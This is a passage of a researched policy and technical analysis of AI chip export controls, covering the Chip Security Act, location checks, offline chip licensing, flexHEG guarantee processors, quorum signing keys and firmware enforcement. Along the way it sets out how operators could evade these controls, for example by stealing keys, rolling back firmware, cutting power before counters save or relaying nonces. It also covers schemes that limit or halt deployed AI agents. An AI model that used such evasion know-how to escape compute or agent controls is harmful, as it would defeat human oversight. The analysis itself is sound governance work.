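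The arrangement also differs from CSET's recommendation that a third party operate the infrastructure. NVIDIA sells the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers that check their location. CSET wants a third party because a supplier has a commercial reason not to look closely at whether a large customer has moved its chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location checks a legal requirement rather than a supplier's policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version applied to high-performance AI chips in two categories of the US export control list. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or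 unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment, rather than the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether a chip has reached a prohibited destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Infobae, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn company declarations and signals from the chip as options, with signals the hardest to evade.

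This flexibility is the bill's best defence because it allows a data centre with no outside network connection to rely on audits. It is also the bill's main weakness, because the law's effect would depend heavily on which option the Commerce Department accepted. Rehman points out that if audit dates are predictable, an operator can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

The sponsors' case starts with how little the government knows about where exported chips go. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The suspected losses are large. Epoch AI, a research group, points to the Super Micro case, which involves $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips. It also cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a Singaporean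 cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

Supporters also argue that companies could implement the checks now. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill mandates no particular technology and leaves it to companies to prove a chip's location. Researchers have already demonstrated a basic delay-based check on NVIDIA's H100. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the chips already contain the necessary key. By one IAPS estimate, implementation could take as little as six months.

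The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

NVIDIA's engineers may be less pessimistic. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November 2026 that the company's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course" they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it, so the claim rests on Foster's word. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence because it shows that NVIDIA can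 collect location data from many chips.

It is hard to argue that the basic measurement is infeasible, particularly since the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. The objection that the system is untested is stronger. The H100 demonstration and use by willing customers show that it works when the operator cooperates. They don't show how it performs against the operators the bill is meant to catch, those who add delays, let chips stop responding or copy keys.

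Opponents also make an economic argument. In Townhall's opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears that new burdens on chips would push customers towards Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. However, he is attacking three bills at once, and the satellite comparison fits the other two better than the Chip Security Act, which would not ban any sale. A foreign customer might still dislike buying a chip that reports its location.

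NVIDIA has also argued that the problem is tiny. According to The Vanguard USA, a spokesperson said the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent. But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have caught, so they can't show that undetected smuggling is small.

By early December 2026, the bill's best chance of passing was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised language from several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to attach to the final text. The Republican Speaker,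 Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions.

Three hearings that week kept NVIDIA under pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) gives Representative Gregory Meeks's account of a closed session with House committee leaders on 1 December. Meeks said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, but did not specifically say they were NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's general counsel appeared before the same committees the next day. On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee and acknowledged the smuggling of computers containing restricted NVIDIA chips. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress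 over AI chip smuggling* reports that his prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as part of the company's response.

Congress had still not passed the bill that day. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. This is a campaigner's guess about a group of measures, not about the Chip Security Act alone.

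### A location is only evidence

If the bill passes and a landmark server detects that a chip is no longer where it should be, the Commerce Department can open an investigation, refer the case to prosecutors or restrict future sales to the company. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named on it. None of these steps stops a chip already running in the wrong country. Avellar and Grunewald say that the methods they describe detect violations but don't enforce compliance on their own.

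The bill's drafters deliberately limited it in this way, partly to answer fears of hidden backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause in the 2025 text that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which disables a device outside a set area). The bill would therefore supply a policy decision point with evidence but create no enforcement point in the chip.

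A correct location also would not reveal who is using the chip. In his opening statement on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers remotely use advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check. The Commerce Department addressed rented computing power with a separate rule in November.

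Foster wants to add the missing control over the chip itself. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he will introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

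## Who makes the decision, and where it is computed

Foster's proposal does not specify who would issue the licence or on what grounds. Deciding whether a chip may run involves two separate jobs before enforcement. Someone writes the rules, such as which sites and firmware versions are acceptable, and someone applies them to a particular chip.

Proposals differ mainly over where the decision is computed. This can happen in the authoriser's offices, in a processor beside the chip, or in a protected environment that also enforces the decision. The choice affects how much the authoriser must learn about the operator's work and how much an attacker gains from one successful break-in.

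### The authoriser applies the rules

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that sends out a nonce, receives a licence and checks its signature. The chip holds no information about the rules behind the licence. Petrie leaves the authoriser's reasoning out of scope, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers.

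An authoriser that decides remotely can use evidence unavailable to the chip, such as a customs record or an inspector's report, and it can change its rules quickly without modifying any hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this discretionary control in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They contrast it with a ruleset that is the same for everyone, which makes it harder for the authority to single out one company. A discretionary authoriser also needs information about each operator to judge its case.

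The signing key is the most valuable target because a thief could use it to issue unlimited valid licences for every chip that trusts it. An attacker who opens a chip finds only the public key, and would have to defeat the circuits of each chip separately. In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can replace it. This also leaves no obvious way to update chips already sold if the signing key is stolen, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches.

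### A processor beside the chip applies the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, move the computation of the decision into the operator's building. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, developed the original concept, and the British research funder ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The authorities write and sign a ruleset. A small, auditable "guarantee processor", sealed in with the accelerator, checks each workload against the ruleset and blocks any that break it. A rule might forbid training a model beyond a certain amount of computation unless it has passed a safety test. The authorities don't need to see the model or the data.

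The guarantee processor can only apply rules about things it can measure. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think it could probably check clock cycles, power use, the number of accelerators and basic communication patterns without the developer's help. Intentions are much harder to check. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip cannot distinguish a user searching for software vulnerabilities to repair them from one searching to exploit them. They doubt that a device could check every relevant rule by itself, so a working system would probably still need some reports to authorities, or discretionary licences for hard cases.

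An attacker who breaks one guarantee processor can run its accelerator without the rules. If they also extract the processor's key, they can sign false claims about that accelerator's work, and other devices may rely on those claims when adding up the computation that went into a model. An attacker who steals enough of the rule-signing keys can sign new rules that loosen the limits on every device or stop every device from working.

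A flaw in the shared design could be even worse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a state that secretly finds such a flaw, unlocks many chips and then refuses to sign any change to the rules. It would then be the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

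### One environment decides and enforces

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint, describes a system that makes and enforces decisions in the same trusted execution environment. The system governs the actions of AI agents (programs that use a model to act with little supervision), not who may run a chip. It is still a useful comparison for chip controls that separate decision from enforcement.

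In Sharma's example, a hospital agent recommends drug doses, and a regulator cuts the maximum dose of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. People outside the protected environment write the new limit and sign it with keys that never enter the environment. Software inside the environment checks the signature and turns the rules into a grammar of permitted outputs. Before the model chooses each token (a word or part of one), this software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, so the agent can't recommend 1.5. The environment also sends a signed record of each decision to outside auditors.

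Sharma claims that a breach makes the system fail closed, because an intruder still lacks the keys to sign new rules. But Sharma also concedes that an attacker who can run code inside the environment compromises both the policy logic and the output filter. The concession is more convincing than the claim, because this attacker doesn't need to forge a rule and can simply switch off the filter and the code that is supposed to halt the system. The attacker could presumably also sign false records, since the records come from the same environment. Sharma mentions StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that breaks the integrity of such environments.

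The evidence for the design doesn't settle this. Sharma used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach, and found no violations in 324 distinct states. The check covered a single agent with three possible actions and assumed that the protected hardware was sound. The preprint sets a target of under a millisecond for enforcement but reports no measurements to support it.

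A hostile operator could also avoid the protected environment by running the model on another machine. Petrie and Aarne point out that software in trusted execution environments can support claims about what a machine ran, but can't stop a developer from using other software without the checks. The arrangement therefore works much better when the operator wants the rule to hold, as a hospital might, than when the operator is a company trying to escape it.

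| Who or what applies the rules | What stolen signing keys give an attacker | What one broken device gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote authoriser | Licences for every chip that trusts the keys | Unlicensed use of that chip |
| flexHEG's guarantee processor | New rules for every device that trusts the keys | Free use of that accelerator, and perhaps false claims about its work |
| Sharma's protected environment | New rules for every agent that trusts the keys | Freedom from the rules on that machine, and perhaps false records |

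### When the authoriser fails

All three arrangements depend on whoever holds the signing keys, and that party can fail too. An attacker may copy or destroy the keys. A government may order the key holder to sign, or to stop signing. The key holder may also refuse a licence to a customer who has broken no rule.

Petrie recommends protecting the signing key from theft with strict physical access controls and hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, because chips that need a licence would be permanently disabled if every copy of the key were lost. But each backup is another copy that someone could steal. He also suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate before anyone can sign.

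Suppose five organisations each hold a different private key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least three of them have signed it. A thief who steals two keys can't authorise anything. If two organisations lose their keys, the other three can still issue licences, although any one of them can now block a licence by refusing to sign. If three lose their keys, the remaining two can't issue licences, so every chip stops when its current allowance runs out.

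Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this kind of check, written for firmware updates. It ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update as soon as it has enough valid signatures. If it counted repeat signatures, a thief with a single key could sign three times.

If there are *n* keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, a forger needs *k* keys, and all licensing stops if *n* − *k* + 1 keys are lost or withheld. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* to make forgery harder also makes a shutdown easier.

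| Signatures needed, out of five | Keys a forger needs | Lost or withheld keys that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

(Aarne and Petrie say that *n* − *k* votes are enough to block a decision, which is one too few. In the three-of-five case, two refusals still leave three willing signers.)

A quorum can be much safer than a single key if the keyholders fail independently. If each key had a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least three of the five being stolen would be about 1 in 100,000. But five organisations that buy the same security module share its flaws, and if three of them are in one country, its government can order all three to sign or to refuse.

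The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to stop chips wrongly or to license them wrongly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states withheld one. This protects lawful users well, but any one of the states could license whatever it liked, and a thief would need only one key. Petrie and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which all or most of a group of governments must sign. An export-control agency would presumably prefer this second scheme, while a buyer who fears being cut off would prefer the first.

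Even with a quorum, a keyholder could deny having issued a secret licence, and outsiders would have little way to check. Anyone with a signed licence can prove that the signers issued it, but according to Petrie and Aarne, proving that a keyholder has *not* signed something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key.

### What flexHEG promises the owner

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept's requirements, divides control between the owner and the authority using three standard terms from information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, and integrity means that nobody can tamper with it. Availability means that nobody can erase the data or stop the computation. The owner must be able to rely on the first two, while the authority controls only availability. Three protections for the owner follow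 from this:

- The mechanism must not help anyone to spy on or interfere with the owner's work covertly, whatever firmware updates come later.
- Its core functions must work with no outgoing connection. Updates could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.
- The authority may restrict the chip only under policies it has openly disclosed, with no secret lever for shutting down someone's work.

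In return, the authority must be able to rely on its restrictions even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner to evade them.

An owner would need a way to check these promises. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and letting outsiders compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. Petrie and colleagues would also separate the guarantee processor from the mechanism that destroys keys or disables a chip after tampering, so that nobody can trigger that mechanism remotely.

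A published design can still contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that rival countries design the components together and justify every choice to one another. If the countries trust each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different answers. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could lock the device by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

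### Changing the rules

A flexHEG device installs a new ruleset only if enough keyholders have signed it. Dalrymple wants updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities can respond to an emergency. The keyholders could also vote to change who holds the keys, so a scheme started by one country could become international without new hardware.

Aarne and Petrie sketch a simple version for a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. All of them must sign each new ruleset, which expires after a set time, such as three months. Expiry forces owners to install new rules, but it also means that an approver that had secretly unlocked its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next ruleset. To prevent this, a majority of approvers could extend the life of the current rules.

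If one approver could grant extensions alone, a state could publicly accept a stricter ruleset while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. The devices there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three, any two approvers could then threaten to withhold an extension from the third.

Updates to the rules could also break the promises to the owner, for instance by requiring a chip to report on its user. Dalrymple proposes permanent limits on what future updates can do. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, conclude that this is most likely infeasible in early versions. Engineers would need a precise definition of "phoning home" or "backdoor" and would have to enforce it with a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. The people who set the rules might also be unwilling to limit their own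 power to change them.

A weaker safeguard is a baseline ruleset that a device would return to when its licence or rules expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it would always permit small-scale computation. It would limit the damage from a dispute among keyholders, but nobody could reliably patch its bugs. Aarne and Petrie also expect it to be very hard to build at first.

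For owners who care most about privacy, Petrie and colleagues think the best option is probably to drop forced updates. The device would then verify only claims its owner chose to make, and perhaps commitments the owner had accepted for a fixed period. An export-control agency would lose what it most wants from the hardware, which is the power to impose new restrictions on an unwilling operator.

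### Backdoors and kill switches

TRT World reported in December 2025 that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned NVIDIA over whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA firmly denied it. Security specialists told the outlet that location checks need not compromise the chip or its user's confidentiality.

A backdoor gives someone secret access and a kill switch lets someone stop the machine, so truthfully denying that a chip has one doesn't rule out the other. Licensing includes the power to stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues say that requiring a licence for general use is effectively a remote off-switch, and Petrie uses the term in his title. Supporters of licensing therefore can't deny that the switch exists and have to defend it.

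A mechanism for stopping unlawful users can also stop lawful ones, whether because of a stolen key, a government order or an ordinary bug. Petrie accepts much of this objection. One of his security goals is that nobody can use the mechanism to block legitimate work, leak data or manipulate results, and he admits that a flaw in it could stop a lawful user's chip. His design also has to send about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the building, which could worry the operator of a data centre with no outside connection.

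Supporters of licensing reply that owners would know about the switch when they bought the chip, and that auditors could inspect it. They add that a licence controls only whether the chip runs and doesn't need access to the owner's data, and that a quorum prevents one government from acting alone. Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments will impose some oversight anyway if they come to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear technology, and that flexHEG could make this oversight more private and more international than the alternatives. Their argument has little force for anyone who doubts that such oversight is coming, and the safeguards so far exist only as designs.

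The offer to share power is also least convincing to the buyers most likely to object. A Chinese company could be sure of its licences only if parties it trusted held enough keys to issue them without American consent. Those parties could then also license smuggled chips, so a US agency enforcing export controls would have good reason to refuse this arrangement.

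## Licences that expire: carrying a decision to the chip

After the keyholders decide whether a chip may run, their decision has to reach the chip. If they decide to stop it, the operator has a strong reason to block the message.

### Why an order to stop fails

An operator can block an order to stop by unplugging the network cable, and a metal enclosure around the server would keep out radio signals too. If the chip has been diverted, the authoriser might not know where to send the order. Petrie concludes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

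His design therefore lets the chip run only while it keeps receiving permission, much as the dead man's handle on a train applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no connection while it computes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early account of the idea from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A security module on the chip would let the chip run only with a current key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

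O'Gara and colleagues cite a similar product already on sale, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences before they can use certain functions of a chip they own. It shows that licensing hardware functions can work commercially. But a regulator often can't take a smuggler to court, as Intel can with a customer who cheats.

### One licence, step by step

Petrie puts thousands of copies of the checking circuit in each chip, and each copy follows the same steps:

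1. The circuit generates a nonce and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
4. Each operation that the circuit permits lowers the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the piece of logic it controls, such as a switch that routes data. The chip's results are then faulty.

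The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so the circuit never has to store it while the power is off, and the operator has no saved number to tamper with. A chip that a smuggler unplugs and ships abroad arrives with no allowance and can't compute until it gets another licence. But the smuggler could send the new nonce to an accomplice at the approved site, who would request a licence as if the chip were still there. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to ask for evidence of location with each request.

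Under this rule, honest operators also lose the rest of a licence at every restart. O'Gara and colleagues consider counters that keep their value when the power fails, but writing every change to flash memory is slow and wears the memory out. If the chip instead saves its count once an hour, an operator can cut the power just before each save and restart from the older count, so that most of an hour's computation goes uncounted each time. A capacitor could hold enough charge to save the final count, or the chip could deduct a fixed penalty whenever it starts, which would be a milder version of Petrie's rule of deducting everything that remains.

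Designers also have to choose what the allowance measures. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the scheme, uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. Its example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. O'Gara and colleagues list other possibilities, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory or between chips. Metering several at once would make tampering harder, because the operator would have to falsify all the readings consistently.

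The choice of counter affects what a "thirty-day licence" means. A counter of operations stops while the chip is idle, so a licence for thirty days of full-speed use could last for months if the chip stayed powered. A counter of clock cycles keeps falling as long as the clock runs, even if the chip is idle.

### Preventing reuse

A chip can reject a replayed licence by using random nonces or by keeping a record of past licences.

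Petrie's main design uses random nonces of 128 bits, which gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. An old licence works again only if the circuit happens to generate a nonce that someone has already had signed. In a footnote, Petrie estimates how likely that is after five years in which a million chips, with 1,000 circuits each, receive two licences per circuit per day. He gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but the correct product is about a tenth of that:

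1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹²

Dividing the number of old licences by 2¹²⁸ gives a chance of about one in 10²⁶ that a new nonce matches one of them, not Petrie's one in 10²⁵. The error makes his design look slightly weaker than it is but has no practical effect. An operator who held every licence ever issued and generated a billion nonces a second would still need about three billion years, on average, to find a match.

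This calculation assumes that the nonces are random. If an operator could make the generator produce only a few different values, old licences would soon work again. Petrie suggests combining the output of several sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to bias all of them.

A chip that keeps a record of the licences it has used doesn't need randomness. In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence carries the number of the chip it is for and its own licence number. The chip accepts a licence only if its licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place to keep this record, because an operator could copy the memory's contents, use a licence, and then restore the copy to use the licence again. Signing the record wouldn't help, since the old copy would also have a valid signature.

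Fuses solve that problem because a burned fuse is hard to restore. But Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip has 100 and burns one per licence, each licence has to last about 18 days for the supply to cover five years. Each restart forfeits the current licence, so restarts use up the supply sooner. On chips already sold, the number of unused fuse bits could therefore determine how long each licence lasts.

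A new chip could have more bits that can be written only once. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes circuits that use antifuses, which start as open connections and close permanently when programmed. He calculates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years, with 1,825 for daily use and 175 for restarts. Programming an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the circuit, and an operator might be able to disable that supply. The circuit should therefore confirm that the bit has changed before it raises the allowance.

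The two methods also differ in how much data must leave the data centre. With random nonces, the owner must send out a new nonce before receiving each licence. With numbered licences, the owner of a disconnected data centre can send the authoriser a list of its chips once, by email if necessary, and receive a series of licences in return. This comes closer to Dalrymple's requirement that the core functions of a flexHEG device work with no outgoing connection.

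The drawback of numbered licences is that an operator can stockpile them. An operator with a year's supply can ignore the authoriser for a year, whereas a licence tied to a random nonce is useful only to the circuit waiting for it. Petrie suggests that chips should attest that they have used their earlier licences before they get more, but the chip would then have to send a message out again. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a real-time clock in the chip so that it can reject licences after their expiry dates. Designers would then have to protect the clock from an operator who tries to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

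### How long a licence should last

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much computation each licence should allow. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an operator turns 10,000 chips to unauthorised use just after each has received a full licence, and never cuts their power. (Petrie's design aims to prevent misuse on this scale or larger.) Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in a well-run training job. On thirty-day licences, the chips can perform

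10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

before they stop. On one-day licences they can perform about 3.5 × 10²³.

Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. With thirty-day licences, the operator could train a model at that threshold after the authoriser had stopped renewing, but with one-day licences it would get less than 4% of the way. A larger fleet of 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

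One-day licences still allow some serious misuse. Ansari cites a finding that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original. One day on 10,000 chips would therefore be enough to fine-tune a model trained at the EU threshold. Short licences are a better defence against training a large new model than against adapting or running a stolen one.

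Licence length also limits only how long a chip can run after its last renewal. If the authoriser takes six months to discover that chips have moved, the chips will run for those six months plus whatever time remains on their licences. Daily renewal shortens that six-month delay only if each request includes fresh evidence and the authoriser checks it.

Longer licences let chips keep running when networks fail. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore a connection or find another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. An operator can also top up its allowance before it runs low, but any reserve that gets a lawful chip through an outage would keep a diverted chip running for just as long.

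| Allowance held in reserve, at full speed | Network outage that a lawful chip can survive | Operations that 10,000 diverted chips can still perform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Under Petrie's power-on rule, even a thirty-day reserve disappears in a power cut. If a storm took out both the electricity and the network, a data centre could not compute after the power came back until someone restored contact with the authoriser. If the chip stored numbered licences instead, only the one in use would be lost.

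Shorter licences also give the authoriser more to do. The figures in Petrie's footnote imply two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and halving the licence length would double that rate. A system that busy has more chances to fail, and its failure is one of the outages operators need to survive.

Each licence states its own length, so an authoriser can vary the length by recipient. The authoriser could give a month to a company that accepts regular inspections and a day to a new distributor in a country with a high risk of diversion.

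### What happens at zero

A fail-open chip, unlike a fail-closed one, keeps running when no valid decision arrives. Lawful users can therefore keep working through an outage, but a hostile operator or a thief can stop decisions from reaching the chip by unplugging a cable. This means a fail-open control binds only operators who choose to stay connected.

Failing closed means that any fault can stop a lawful user's chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If one renewal in 10,000 went wrong, a cluster of 10,000 chips on daily licences would lose an average of one chip a day. Even an attacker who couldn't unlock any chips could do great damage by keeping the authoriser's servers offline until everyone's reserves ran out.

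Slowing the chip down is a compromise. Ansari describes a version of offline licensing from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. In the example above, 10,000 diverted chips would then do the work of 100 and need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A million chips at 1% would still perform that many in a month. For a lawful operator, 1% might be enough to save work and diagnose the fault, but not to keep serving customers.

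*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to full shutdown on other grounds, arguing that not every threat calls for a complete halt and that stopping a whole chip disrupts any other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can continuously vary the limit on a chip's performance. The objection is strong for a cloud company with one bad customer among many, but weak for a smuggled chip, since all the work on it is unauthorised.

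### A slow loop and a fast loop

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses the same kind of licence to govern AI agents that are already deployed. The people an agent affects would decide at regular intervals whether it may continue and how much computation it gets. The design separates these decisions from their enforcement because the two run at very different speeds.

The slow loop runs online, once per period. The authority reaches a decision and signs a licence that specifies a model, a computation budget, a start and end time, and a policy. The fast loop runs offline on the accelerator each time the agent uses its model. The hardware subtracts the computation from the budget and halts the agent when the budget runs out or the licence expires. It also enforces a fixed ceiling, based on safety evaluations, that no licence can exceed. At the end of the period, the hardware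 sends back signed evidence of which model ran and how much computation it used, and the slow loop begins again.

Chandra and colleagues insist that nothing in the fast loop may depend on reaching the authority. The speed of the hardware makes this almost unavoidable. The chip in the earlier example performs four trillion operations in the 10 milliseconds that a message might take to reach a server and return. The NIST model, in which each request for a resource gets its own decision, can't be applied to individual operations, so the authority has to approve them in bulk.

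If the authority grants approval in bulk, it can't reverse its decision until the licence ends. If the affected people vote to stop an agent on the second day of a thirty-day licence, the agent may run for another 28 days. But Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause for review with due process rather than an instant kill switch, partly because they say companies would otherwise refuse to adopt the system. Since the licence will expire whether or not a review has finished, a slow review could stop an agent that deserved to continue unless the authority issued a short extension.

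The four items in the licence place different demands on the hardware. A budget needs only a secure counter, as long as it is set in a unit the hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time. Start and end times need a clock that the operator can't adjust. The chip can enforce the choice of model and the policy only if it can identify the software it is running, which Petrie's circuits aren't designed to do.

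*Resourced Authority* is a theoretical paper that takes its hardware from other proposals, which it describes as already prototyping this kind of enforcement. Ansari's survey, however, classes hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, and cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

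## Enforcement in firmware, in a guarded processor and in the chip's own circuits

A licence works only if something can stop the chip when the licence's allowance runs out. Engineers could put that mechanism in the chip's firmware, in a separate processor sealed in with the chip, or in thousands of places in the chip's own circuits. Putting it deeper in the hardware should leave the operator fewer ways to remove it, but it also takes longer to build, and a chip maker can't add new circuits to chips that have already left the factory.

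### Firmware

Changing the firmware would be quickest. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware checks for a licence and blocks computation without one. It doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another, so Petrie thinks it would probably be simpler to write than NVIDIA's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

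The licence check needs hardware that protects the firmware. Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but the maker also signed older versions that have no licence check, and an operator could reinstall one. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip reject any version below a minimum number, which is stored in memory where it can only increase.

Suppose a chip arrives with firmware version 10 and a minimum allowed version of 10, and its maker then releases version 11 with the licence check. An operator who installs version 11 can still go back to version 10 until the minimum rises to 11. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the minimum when they install the update, and the chip to attest that they have done so. If version 11 has a flaw, the maker has to release version 12 and repeat the process, but an owner who ignores version 12 can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

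Petrie and Aarne suggest stating a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that a chip with older firmware would stop until its owner updated it. This is a partial remedy, because it wouldn't help if the flaw let the chip run without any licence.

Petrie infers that NVIDIA's H100 already has the essential features. NVIDIA's product brief lists secure boot and rollback protection, and rollback protection requires memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. If he is right, NVIDIA could extend the scheme to existing H100s with an update, provided their owners installed it.

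The regulator would have to trust the chip maker a great deal, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware and only the maker's signature protects it. Anyone who steals the maker's signing key, or persuades an employee to sign altered firmware, can remove the licence check or substitute another key. Petrie wants independent reviewers to test the firmware because a chip maker may give priority to keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. Petrie and Aarne warn that firmware on a proprietary chip may be harder to audit than a dedicated processor.

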